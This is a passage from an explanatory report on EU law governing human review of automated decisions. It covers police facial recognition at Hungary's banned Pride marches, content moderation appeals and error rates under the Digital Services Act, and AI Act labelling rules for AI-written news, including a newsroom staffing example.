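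A second reviewer would not have helped Glukhin, because two competent people could have compared the photographs, correctly confirmed his identity and sent the police to arrest him. The judgment in his case concerns Russia, which had left the Convention system by the time of the ruling, but it guides how courts in the EU interpret the corresponding Charter rights.

### Hungary's ban on Pride

On 18 March 2025, Hungary's parliament adopted a law that banned certain assemblies and widened the use of facial recognition. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), proposals by several civil society groups for changing the assembly rules, quotes the main provisions. A clause of the 2021 child protection law already restricted material showing or promoting homosexuality or gender transition to minors. The new section 13/A of the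 assembly law prohibited any gathering that breached this clause or displayed an essential element of the restricted content. According to the Committee, the declared aim was to stop Budapest Pride.

Anyone who took part after the police had expressly announced at the scene that the gathering was prohibited committed a petty offence. *Hungary Orban tampering again with constitution to ban LGBTQ demonstrations* (Eunews, 2025) reports a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €487. An appeal did not suspend payment, and the tax authority could collect the fine after 30 days.

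From 15 April 2025, Hungarian police could use automated facial recognition for any petty offence, whereas previously the offence had to be punishable by detention. The wider rule also covers jaywalking, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*, so it is not limited to Pride.

A correct match would not be enough to prove the offence, because even two reviewers who made no mistakes would establish only who the person was. A photograph may show that someone was in the crowd, but it rarely shows whether they heard the police announcement.

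The Office of the President of Hungary defended the law as a proportionate way to protect children that left the substance of the right of assembly untouched. It added that judges would decide which events were affected. But the Hungarian Helsinki Committee describes Supreme Court rulings under which any appearance of homosexuality or transgender identity at a gathering made it unlawful. If that account is right, the restriction depended on the demonstrators' message, which makes the President's argument hard to accept.

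The law may also have conflicted with the AI Act. ECNL, a European organisation that works on civil society law, and its partners concluded that it probably violated the ban on live identification (*Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*). Attending a banned march is not one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II, so scanning the crowd live to fine participants would be unlawful. However, the Hungarian Parliament's text allows authorities to submit a facial image they already hold or have recorded, which is also consistent with identifying people later. The restrictions on later identification in Article 26(10) did not yet apply.

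The answer therefore depends on how quickly the police ran the searches. ECNL reports that people saw facial recognition vans at the 2025 Budapest and Pécs Prides, but this does not establish that the vans were identifying people live. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. About a year after the law passed, ECNL still described the use of facial recognition in Hungary as unchallenged.

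### What has happened to the law since

According to ECNL, an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people attended Budapest Pride in June 2025 despite the ban. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ) notes in *Pride betiltás* (2025), a guide for people planning to attend the Pécs march, that the authorities did not fine the participants. They pursued the organisers instead, and prosecutors charged Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, in January 2026 and the organiser of Pécs Pride in February.

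Viktor Orbán's government lost the election in April 2026. On 21 April, the Court of Justice ruled that the child protection provisions behind the assembly ban violated EU law, including the EU's founding values. The police accepted the notice for the 2026 Budapest Pride, but the 2025 provisions were still in force in mid-June, as HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reports. Civil society groups asked parliament to repeal section 13/A and return facial recognition to its earlier scope.

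On 13 October 2026, Parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the child protection law's restrictions on portraying or promoting sexual and gender diversity, according to *Hungary votes to scrap anti-LGBTQ+ restrictions introduced under Viktor Orbán* (Wells, 2026). The new text targets content that could seriously harm a child's development. Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions from 2021 child protection* (2026) adds that human rights advocates called for a review of other discriminatory laws from the Orbán years. Neither account mentions a repeal of the assembly ban or the facial recognition rule.

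The October vote weakens the legal basis for banning Pride, because section 13/A relied on the restrictions that parliament has now removed. If the section still stands and refers to the new wording, the police would have to argue that a march could seriously harm children. That test is vague, but much harder to meet.

The 2025 facial recognition rule covers all petty offences and does not depend on the child protection law, so the October change would not remove it. Attending a banned assembly was already a petty offence before 2025. Unless parliament also restores the earlier limits, the police could use facial recognition against people at any other demonstration they prohibit.

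### When the match is correct

Better reviewers would protect people from being mistaken for someone else. But a correct match harms a demonstrator who fears that an employer, a relative or a future government will learn they attended. A more accurate system makes that harm more likely.

Suppose the police searched for the names of all 50,000 people in the earlier example, and two reviewers correctly confirmed every match. The search would satisfy Article 14(5). The police would also have a complete list of who attended, which could reveal political opinions or sexual orientation, and the two reviewers would have seen the names.

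People may stay away from a protest even if the police never run a search, because they cannot tell from the street whether a camera is only recording or how long the footage will be kept. In the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Submission to the UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Peaceful Assembly*, three Hungarian organisations object that the 2025 rule lets the authorities capture, analyse and keep peaceful demonstrators' biometric data even if they have done nothing wrong. A clear ban on searching images of peaceful assemblies, with short deletion periods and outside inspection, would address that fear more directly than adding another reviewer.

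The threat may have kept people away from the Budapest march despite its record turnout. The march had also become a protest against the government, which probably attracted people who would not otherwise have come. The turnout figure does not measure how many others stayed at home, and those with the most to lose from being recognised, such as a teacher who has not come out at work, may have been the most likely to stay away.

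## Human review of content moderation decisions

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply when a platform's software deletes a post, because no use listed in Annex III matches ordinary content moderation. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, which has applied in full since February 2024, the post's author can usually still get a person involved, but has to complain first. Until then, the decision may be fully automated.

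Suppose a user in Portugal quotes a racist slur in a post criticising a politician for using it. The platform's software recognises the word, classifies the post as hate speech and removes it within seconds. The removal is a mistake, because the platform's rules allow people to quote slurs to condemn them.

### Removal and the statement of reasons

The DSA does not require a person to review a post before a platform removes it. It also does not require platforms to filter posts, since Article 8 rules out a general obligation to monitor users. Platforms filter mostly to enforce their own rules. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' terms and conditions.

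Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, entitles the nurse to a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The platform must name the rule, explain why the post breaks it, disclose any software it used to find the post or decide what to do with it, and explain how to challenge the decision. The same duty applies when a platform suspends an account or demotes a post. The duty matters most for demotion, because the person who posted it can still see the post and might never notice that others can't.

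Platforms do not have to give reasons for restricting "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is roughly spam. The legal exception depends on what the post is, but in practice its use depends on how the filter classifies the post. If a filter mistakes a campaign group's posts for spam, the group may have them removed without an explanation.

### The internal complaint

Under Article 20, the nurse has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The DSA's main rule on human review is Article 20(6), which requires the platform to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by software alone.

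Software may therefore sort the complaints and suggest an outcome, but it is unclear how much a person must add. It seems better to require a qualified person to consider each complaint. If a team leader watching over an automated queue counted as supervision, as a platform could argue, the ban on purely automated decisions would add almost nothing. In the nurse's case, "appropriately qualified" should include reading Portuguese well enough to recognise a quotation.

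Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires human overseers to have authority and support as well as competence and training, while Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act mentions only qualifications. A qualified reviewer who has only 30 seconds per complaint may still miss quotation marks showing that the user was quoting someone else.

Platforms run by micro and small enterprises are exempt from the complaint rules unless they are very large platforms. If the nurse had posted on a small local forum, its operator would have to give reasons but would not have to offer a human review.

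### Out-of-court settlement

If the platform rejects the complaint, Article 21 lets the nurse take the dispute to a certified settlement body. The nurse may also go to the body without complaining to the platform first, or go to court at any stage. The body must be independent of the platforms and may charge users no more than a nominal fee. It normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the decision does not bind them.

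One of these bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, it started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, a review body created and funded by Meta. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a typical success. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

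The nurse would find the process harder. The Centre accepts posts in most languages spoken in the EU, but users must fill in its form in one of seven languages, which don't include Portuguese. A decision takes 65 days on average, and the argument about the politician's remark would probably be over by then.

The Centre also checks only whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions that refer to human rights. If the platform's rules banned every use of the slur, even in quotation, the Centre would have little basis for helping.

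### The DSA's own Article 14

Article 14 of the DSA, which is easy to confuse with Article 14 of the AI Act, covers terms and conditions. Paragraph 1 requires platforms to explain in their terms how they moderate content, including their use of algorithms and human review. Under paragraph 4, they must apply and enforce their restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and the freedom and pluralism of the media.

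The Charter does not generally bind private companies, and platforms make nearly all their decisions under their own terms, so this paragraph is what brings the Charter into everyday moderation. In the nurse's case, it supports the argument that a warning screen would have been enough even if the post had broken a rule. It is less useful for challenging the rule itself, because it covers how platforms apply and enforce restrictions. The phrase "due regard" also leaves a platform considerable freedom over the result.

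Paragraph 4 does not mention human review. A list of banned words can't determine what is proportionate, but a modern language model can often distinguish quotation from endorsement, so a platform could argue that good software satisfies the paragraph in most cases. People would still have to set the confidence threshold at which the model deletes a post, and that choice affects far more speech than the decision on any single complaint.

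### Terrorist content

The rule closest to Article 14 of the AI Act is Article 5(3) of the European Union's Regulation 2021/784 on terrorist content online. It applies to hosting services that a national authority has formally found to be exposed to such content, for example after two or more final removal orders within 12 months. These services must take specific measures against terrorist content. If those measures are technical, Article 5(3) requires effective safeguards against removing other material by mistake, "in particular through human oversight and verification", whether or not anyone has complained.

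The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reads this as requiring human oversight of automated tools. The text is slightly less strict, because "in particular" allows for other safeguards and recital 23 adds "where appropriate". But under recital 24, the authority should check that a service using automated tools has the capacity for human oversight, so a fully automated system would be hard to defend.

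People are needed here because the definition depends on purpose. Article 1(3) excludes material shared for education, journalism, art, research or countering terrorism, and requires an assessment of the true purpose. The same video of an attack may be propaganda on one account and news on another, and software that only recognises the file can't tell which it is.

The Regulation does not oblige any service to use automated tools, so a service can avoid the verification duty by relying on staff and user reports. When an authority orders a removal, the service has one hour to comply, which leaves little time for review, and the human judgement is the authority's. If the order comes from another member state, the authority where the service is established can examine it within 72 hours and cancel its effect if the order seriously or manifestly infringes fundamental rights.

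### Copyright filters and the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice examined automated filtering most closely in a copyright case, *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), C-401/19. Article 17 of the Copyright Directive makes content-sharing platforms liable for users' uploads unless, among other things, they use best efforts to block works that rightholders have identified. Poland asked the Court to annul this duty, arguing that it would force platforms to scan everything before publication.

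The Court agreed with much of Poland's description. It accepted that platforms may have to use automatic filters, depending on how many files users upload, and noted that nobody at the hearing could name an alternative. It also held that this limits freedom of expression, and that safeguards matter all the more when an automated process causes the interference. It nevertheless upheld Article 17 because the Directive contains enough of them. The most important for users are these:

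- Platforms may not use measures that filter and block lawful uploads. The Directive prescribes this as a result, whereas platforms need only make their best efforts to block infringing works.
- Nobody may require a platform to block content if it would have to make its own independent assessment to find the content unlawful.
- Users can complain about a wrongful block, and the platform must handle the complaint without undue delay and with human review. They must also have access to out-of-court settlement and the courts.

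Human review comes late in this scheme, after a platform has blocked lawful content despite the other safeguards. The judgment therefore gives little support to a platform that runs a crude filter and relies on complaints to correct its errors. The CJEU had already held that a filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content is incompatible with freedom of expression.

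The judgment does not extend the same conditions to the nurse's post. The Court attributed the restriction to the EU legislature because the Directive imposed the duty that led to filtering, but no law required the nurse's platform to search for slurs. The nurse has to rely on Article 14(4) of the DSA, which is vaguer.

### Advance notice for the media

A newspaper that quoted the same slur would have more protection. Under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, before a very large platform removes a media outlet's content, it must tell the outlet that it intends to do so, explain why, and allow 24 hours for a reply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)*. The outlet must first declare that it meets certain conditions, including that it publishes AI-generated content only under human review or editorial control.

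Article 18 gives outlets notice, time to respond and priority for their appeals, but it does not prevent removal, as Luxembourg's media regulator, ALIA, points out. The protection also has a large exception. Breton (2024), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, confirmed that the advance-notice rule does not apply when platforms act to comply with their obligations under the DSA. A platform that classifies a removal as reducing a systemic risk may therefore be able to skip the 24-hour notice period.

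The European Media Freedom Act gives media outlets a day's notice before readers lose access to their content, which is the right time for a safeguard. Limiting it to media outlets is defensible because they are accountable for what they publish, and giving everyone a day's notice would keep scams and threats online longer. But the limit excludes eyewitnesses who post videos before any journalist arrives. Hungary has asked the Court of Justice to annul the whole Act, and the case was still pending in January 2026, when the Civil Liberties Union for Europe submitted its observations (Liberties, 2026).

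### How much of moderation is automated

Platforms send their statements of reasons to a public database and also publish summary reports, which have followed a common template since July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the database with the reports for the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. The database contained 630 million statements from these platforms for July to December 2025.

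TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. The other platforms' figures are less credible. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although Meta's reports describe extensive automated moderation. Pinterest marked 99% as partially automated, yet reported very high levels of full automation in its summary. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X recorded the decisions on the same day that the content appeared. X submitted about 220,000 statements, all about illegal content, but reported nearly 21 million actions under its own terms in its summary report.

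An earlier analysis of 439 million statements, *Trading nuance for scale*, found that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. This is probably still broadly true, but an exact percentage for all platforms would be falsely precise. When a platform describes a decision as "partially automated", the user also cannot tell whether a person read the post or only configured the filter.

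### Reported error rates

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. Very large platforms must break these down by official EU language. The figures for the second half of 2025 come from the platforms themselves:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
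| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

*Accuracy* is the share of all the software's decisions that are right, including decisions to leave posts alone. It is not very informative when violations are rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a filter that never removes anything is 99.9% accurate. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, so it matters most to people whose posts are removed. *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software finds. YouTube's recall is so low that the company may have calculated it differently from the other companies.

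Even a precise system makes many mistakes at this scale. TikTok submitted about 169 million statements in six months. If its 97.6% precision applied to the 91% it marked as fully automated, about 3.7 million of those decisions were wrong, or about 20,000 a day.

Results in smaller languages may also be much worse than the overall figures. Facebook and Instagram reported separate figures for all 24 official EU languages, but X did so for only seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead, so a figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of content. Pinterest gave no breakdown.

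### The moderators

Very large platforms must also report how many moderators they have for each official language. Trujillo and colleagues warn that a moderator proficient in several languages may be counted several times, so adding up the figures for each language overstates the workforce. Meta reported that all its moderators are proficient in English and that only 4% work exclusively in it. YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do. X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

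Even an accurate count of Meta's Portuguese-speaking moderators would overstate how many are available for the nurse's case, because they also review content from outside the EU. That presumably includes content from Brazil, which has about 20 times as many people as Portugal. Moderators who know the language also don't necessarily know the country's politics. A Brazilian moderator may understand the post perfectly and not know that the politician used the slur last week.

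The DSA requires platforms to report the training and assistance they give moderators, but not how many cases each moderator handles in a shift, how long they have for each case, or how long they stay in the job. Those figures would reveal more about the quality of review than the number of moderators does. Without the time per case, outsiders can't repeat for a platform the staffing calculation for the campaign chatbot, which depended on minutes per alert. The work can also involve hours of violent or abusive material, and a reviewer who is exhausted or numbed by it is more likely to accept whatever the software suggests.

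According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems in two years, or about 226,000 a day across all platforms. If each complaint takes four minutes and each reviewer does six hours of concentrated work a day, roughly 2,500 reviewers on duty each day could handle them. These companies can afford to consider every complaint individually, although it is expensive.

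### What a reversal rate shows

Platforms reversed 30% of those 165 million decisions, or almost 50 million. Human review after a complaint therefore corrects many mistakes. The 30% covers only contested decisions, so it is not an error rate for moderation as a whole.

The share of contested removals that a platform reverses does not show how many of its removals were wrong. Suppose a platform removes one million posts, users contest 20,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 6,000 posts, a reversal rate of 30%. If everyone with a good case complained, only 6,000 removals (0.6%) were wrong. If the uncontested removals were wrong as often as the contested ones, 300,000 removals were wrong.

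People who are sure they did nothing wrong are probably more likely to complain, which would make the true error rate lower than 30%. But many people don't complain because they don't understand the notice, don't care enough about one post, or fear drawing attention to their account.

A low reversal rate does not prove that the filter is good, either. A platform that rejected every complaint without reading it would report a rate of 0%. Complaint reviewers will also confirm many of the software's errors if they miss the same things it does, or if they see its decision before they read the post.

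Settlement bodies provide a more independent check, but on an even smaller and less typical group of cases. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content in nearly 3,000 disputes and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. The rate was 52% where the platform had removed content, 63% where it had left reported content up, and 35% for suspended accounts. On hate speech, the category in the nurse's case, it overturned 35 of 77 removals and disagreed with 70% of more than 1,400 decisions to leave reported posts up. Platforms often make mistakes in both directions in contested cases, so a stricter or laxer filter would only reduce one kind of mistake by increasing the other.

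In 72% of the Centre's decisions, the platform did not provide the disputed content, and the Centre found for the user by default. Including those decisions, users won 88% of the time, but nobody independent had reviewed the content in most of the cases they won. The problem is worst for people who lost their accounts. They submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes, and the Centre received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150.

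Even the 59% may be skewed, because platforms influence which cases the Centre can examine and might hand over content more readily when they expect to win. The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that another settlement body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. User Rights is not necessarily stricter than the Centre, since the two bodies may receive different disputes and count them differently.

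### A right afterwards and a design duty beforehand

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a personal right to challenge a content moderation decision. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer then chooses the overseer, but someone affected by the system cannot use Article 14 to make that overseer review their case.

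But a successful complaint by the nurse restores only one post, and the filter may delete the next quotation of the same slur an hour later. An overseer with the abilities listed in Article 14(4) could notice that removals in Portuguese had tripled since the politician's speech, pause the rule and restore all the affected posts, including those of people who never complained. The DSA's duties on systemic risk may lead a very large platform to do the same, but they do not require it to give any particular person that ability.

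The main arguments for extending Article 14 to content moderation are that some users never complain about removals and that complaints come after the harm has begun. A post about today's vote, for example, loses much of its value by tomorrow. Legislators can require human verification of automated removals even when no one has complained, as they did in the terrorist content rule.

Opponents of human review have a good argument against approving every removal individually, but Article 14 also allows overseers to supervise a running system. The eight platforms submitted about 3.4 million statements of reasons a day, and at four minutes each, checking them all would take some 38,000 people on duty every day. More reviewers would also mean more people reading users' posts and looking at disturbing material. If software had to wait for their approval, fraud and threats would stay online longer.

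The better objection to extending Article 14 to content moderation is that it could give regulators more power over speech. If market surveillance authorities could use their AI Act powers on moderation software, they could press a platform to change what its filter removes. An authority under political pressure could describe a lenient filter as a risk to fundamental rights. The DSA already carries some of this danger, but a second set of regulators would add to it. Extending Article 14 would also require conformity assessments and technical documentation for filters that platforms may adjust several times a day.

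A narrower amendment to the DSA would bring most of the benefit. It could require very large platforms to give a named team the power to pause a filter, and to have people regularly recheck a random sample of uncontested removals. With 1,000 removals in each of the 24 official languages, a platform could estimate an error rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points per language. Rechecking all 24,000 at four minutes each would take 1,600 hours, or 267 six-hour working days for one reviewer. The reviewers would have to judge the posts without seeing the software's decision, and outsiders would need access to part of the sample, because a platform has an interest in finding that its own filter works.

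## Human review of AI-written news and public-interest text

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to disclose when they have used AI to write or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exception gives publishers a reason to have a person review the text before publication, whereas on platforms a person usually reviews an automated decision only after someone complains.

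The labelling rule in Article 50(4) is separate from Article 14. Human review can exempt an article from labelling, but it can't take a persuasion chatbot out of the high-risk class. Newsroom writing tools are generally not high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't require anyone to oversee them. Article 50(4) doesn't require oversight either, since a newspaper may publish AI-written articles that no one has read as long as it labels them. If a system is high-risk, its deployer has to follow both sets of rules, because paragraph 6 of the European Union's *Art. 50 AI Act* leaves the high-risk requirements unaffected.

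### Which texts need a label

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are final but not binding, contain the most detailed reading of the rule. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. Posts in a small private chat group or on a company's internal network don't count. The rule covers only text meant to convey knowledge, opinions or facts. "Public interest" includes politics, public services, justice, health, the environment and consumer safety, as well as any economic, scientific or cultural development that people may want to debate.

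The rule therefore covers much more than newspapers. The Commission's examples include a lifestyle article on how diets affect a disease, investor information on a listed company's website and a weather institute's storm warning on social media. The rule does not cover fantasy novels. It also does not cover news summaries that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for them, because these do not count as published, although the chatbot may have more readers than most newspapers.

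The organisation is the deployer, not the individual journalist. The Act's exclusion of personal use doesn't cover people who regularly earn money from the activity, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A platform that only hosts someone else's article doesn't have to label it.

### When the rule started to apply

Article 50 has applied to publishers since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added a grace period only for Article 50(2), which requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI output. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Publishers got no extra time for their labels, and they can't rely on the exemption for older high-risk systems, so it doesn't matter when a newspaper bought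 its writing tool.

Whether the labelling rule covers a text depends on when it is published. If a newspaper publishes an AI-written article in September 2026, the article needs a label unless someone reviewed it, even if it was written in July. For deepfakes, the European Commission goes by the date of creation and only encourages labels on older material. On that reading, a fake video made in July 2026 could first appear in an election campaign years later without a label.

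### Deepfakes, art and satire

Human review removes the labelling requirement only for text. A *deepfake* is an AI-generated or altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. It needs a label even after an editor has checked it. A newspaper that clones its podcast presenters' voices must disclose this even if the presenters wrote every word.

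A lighter rule applies if the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. For example, a film can carry the notice in its credits, and a gallery can print it on the entrance ticket.

The European Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. If the audience might not recognise the satire, or if the work also informs, the ordinary label applies. The restriction is modest, since it requires a more prominent label rather than banning the work. But a label on the first frame can still ruin deadpan humour, which often works because the audience takes a moment to notice the joke.

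In June 2026, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) publicised a letter asking the Commission to limit the definition of deepfakes to content with a real risk of deception and to exclude fictitious, non-deceptive content. The final guidelines partly meet this request by taking account of what the audience expects. But they also treat a realistic person who never lived as "existing" if such a person could plausibly have lived, which is a very broad reading of the word.

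Article 50(4) has no lighter rule for satirical text. An AI-written spoof column about a minister conveys opinions on politics, so it probably needs the full label unless someone reviews it. Fact-checking a spoof is awkward because much of it is false on purpose. A sensible reviewer would check the real events behind the jokes and whether readers might mistake the inventions for news.

### What the reviewer has to do

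Under the guidelines, *human review* means a "deliberate examination of the substance" by at least one person with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. *Editorial control* means that someone such as an editor-in-chief actually exercises the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. It also includes fact-checking.

Either is enough, and they differ mainly in who does the work. An editor has the power to stop publication, but a professor who reviews a research centre's blog post may not.

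The Act mentions neither fact-checking nor expertise, so the Court of Justice could accept a less demanding review. It is very unlikely to accept a review that ignored the text's claims, because the exemption would then have no purpose. The Commission's question-and-answer page mentions fact-checking only when discussing editorial control, so a publisher that reads only that page could easily set its standard for human review too low.

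The European Commission rules out several shortcuts:

- correcting only spelling and grammar
- having an editorial policy that nobody applies to the text
- leaving the review to software
- approving the text without engaging with its substance

The exemption from labelling depends on a person having reviewed the text, not on the text being accurate. A publisher therefore can't avoid the label by having a second AI system check the first, even if the second system finds more errors than a human editor would. For the same reason, a mistake in an unlabelled article doesn't prove that nobody reviewed it.

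If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the publisher loses the exemption. For example, if an editor approves an article about the proposed closure of a hospital, and AI then drops the word "proposed" when shortening it for the newspaper's app, the app version needs a label or another review. Newsrooms that automatically rewrite headlines, translate articles or produce summaries after approval will have to change that routine or label the results.

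### Editorial responsibility

The exemption also requires a person or organisation to hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The European Commission adds that this party's identity and contact details should be easy to find, for instance in a website's legal notice.

EU media law defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection and organisation of what an outlet publishes. The Commission wants publishers and authorities to read Article 50(4) in line with that definition, but it also lets organisations outside the media, such as a research centre or a listed company, take on the responsibility. Taylor Wessing points out in *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* that an outlet that declares human oversight of its AI content so that platforms will notify it before removing content is in effect also claiming the Article 50(4) exemption.

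An established newspaper already meets this condition because it is legally responsible for what it prints. The condition matters more for anonymous websites. An operator that wants to publish AI-written political articles without a label has to give a name, so people can also find out whom to sue.

### The code of practice and its records

Publishers can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on AI-generated content*. A publisher that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance another way and can expect more questions from the authorities.

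For text that needs a label, the code requires an icon or similar label based on the letters "AI", placed, for example, above the text or near the headline. The publisher may choose to label only the part that AI wrote or changed.

The records it expects depend on the publisher. Media companies that already work under editorial standards and media regulation may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that names the person or organisation with editorial responsibility and outlines the measures and staff they devote to review. They do not have to document individual reviews.

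Record-keeping was disputed while the code was being drafted. In February 2026, the Swedish Union of Journalists and Norwegian Union of Journalists' *Innspill fra SJF og NJ om redaksjonell uavhengighet i KI forordningen* (2026) called the proposed procedures and documentation a direct interference with editorial freedom. A month later, HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026) still told publishers to expect "documented procedures evidencing human oversight". The final code is much less demanding for the press, and states that the commitment on review must not affect editorial independence or the protection of sources. The unions had reason for concern, because a record of how an editor verified a leaked document could help an authority identify the source.

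### Why reviewed text is exempt

The press-freedom argument for the exemption is that a newspaper should decide for itself how to produce an article and then answer for the result. A required label is a statement the law makes a publisher print. If every use of AI required one, an authority that disliked a newspaper's coverage could question the paper about its editing. Readers still have some protection without a label, because the publisher is liable for a defamatory article whether a journalist or a language model wrote the first draft.

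Before the labelling rule applied, EMMA and ENPA (2025), which represent European magazine and newspaper publishers, wanted clear labels on synthetic content. They did not want labelling to disadvantage editorial teams that use AI and have a person properly review the final product.

The argument is convincing for a newspaper with working editors, but the exemption covers far more than the press. The Commission's examples of exempt text include sustainability reports that a listed company's own compliance staff have reviewed. The reviewer does not have to be independent, so a political party could publish an AI-written attack on a rival's tax plan without a label if a knowledgeable party employee had checked the facts and the party took responsibility for the text. Press freedom does little to justify that, although parties have their own freedom of expression.

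Readers may also simply want to know whether AI was used. *AI-generated journalism* (2024), an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review* on media organisations that use generative AI, called for more attention to readers' interests in working out the transparency rules. Because of the exemption, readers can't conclude from a missing label that a person wrote the article. According to the code, a label informs people of the text's artificial origin, not how far they can trust it.

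### A newsroom with 200 AI-drafted items a day

The guidelines forbid a publisher from removing the label after only a quick glance at the text, but the public cannot tell from an article whether an editor read it for ten seconds or checked it for 15 minutes. Suppose a regional newspaper publishes 200 AI-drafted items a day on council decisions, court cases, health and roadworks. Its publisher holds editorial responsibility, and each editor can check carefully for six hours a day.

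| What the editors do | Hours of work | Editors needed | Items that can go without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every headline, 30 seconds each | 1.7 | 1 | None |
| Edit and fact-check every item, 15 minutes each | 50 | 9 | 200 |
| Edit and fact-check a random 20 items | 5 | 1 | 20 |

Checking only the headlines does not meet the rule, even if the editor-in-chief does it, because nobody has examined what the articles claim. A full edit plausibly meets it if the editors know the subjects and can change or reject the drafts.

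Sampling is harder to assess. It is a sensible way to supervise the writing tool, since an editor might notice that the tool keeps confusing a council's budget with its debt. But the exemption applies to text that has undergone review, and 180 of the 200 items have not. The newspaper would have a weak argument if it claimed that its editor-in-chief controls every item by checking a sample, because the Commission requires control over the content in practice, and an editorial policy alone is not enough. A small random sample would also miss most errors, as with the campaign chatbot.

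The 15 minutes are only an assumption. If all 200 items were short summaries of articles that the newspaper's journalists had already checked, an editor could compare each one with the original in perhaps four minutes, and three editors would be enough. Checking an item based on a 90-page budget could take an hour.

A mixed approach would probably suit this newspaper best. It could label 140 routine items and fully edit the 60 about politics, courts and health, which would take 15 hours and three editors. Readers would see a label wherever nobody had checked the text, and the editors would spend their time on the items where a mistake would do the most harm.

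A newspaper may be tempted not to label AI-written text if it thinks labels put readers off. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency Project Description* (2026) describes the labelling duty as one that "depends on the strength of editorial arrangements". The centre's study will compare what European news organisations say about their review procedures with what their audiences can see.

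Staffing figures would reveal the worst cases. If the newspaper published all 200 items without labels and had only two editors on duty, they would have 3.6 minutes for each item, which is too little to review original reporting on a court case. Staffing figures would not show which articles went unread, but the newspaper's editing software could if it logged when an editor opened each draft, what they changed and when they approved it. The code does not require such a log, although the newspaper could keep one without recording anything about its sources.

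## When human review counts in law, and how it is enforced

A newspaper that barely reads its AI-written articles must label them. In data protection law, an equally superficial review can make a decision unlawful. The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Courts and regulators have had years to work out when a person's involvement counts under it, whereas nobody has yet had to comply with Article 14 of the AI Act.

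### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

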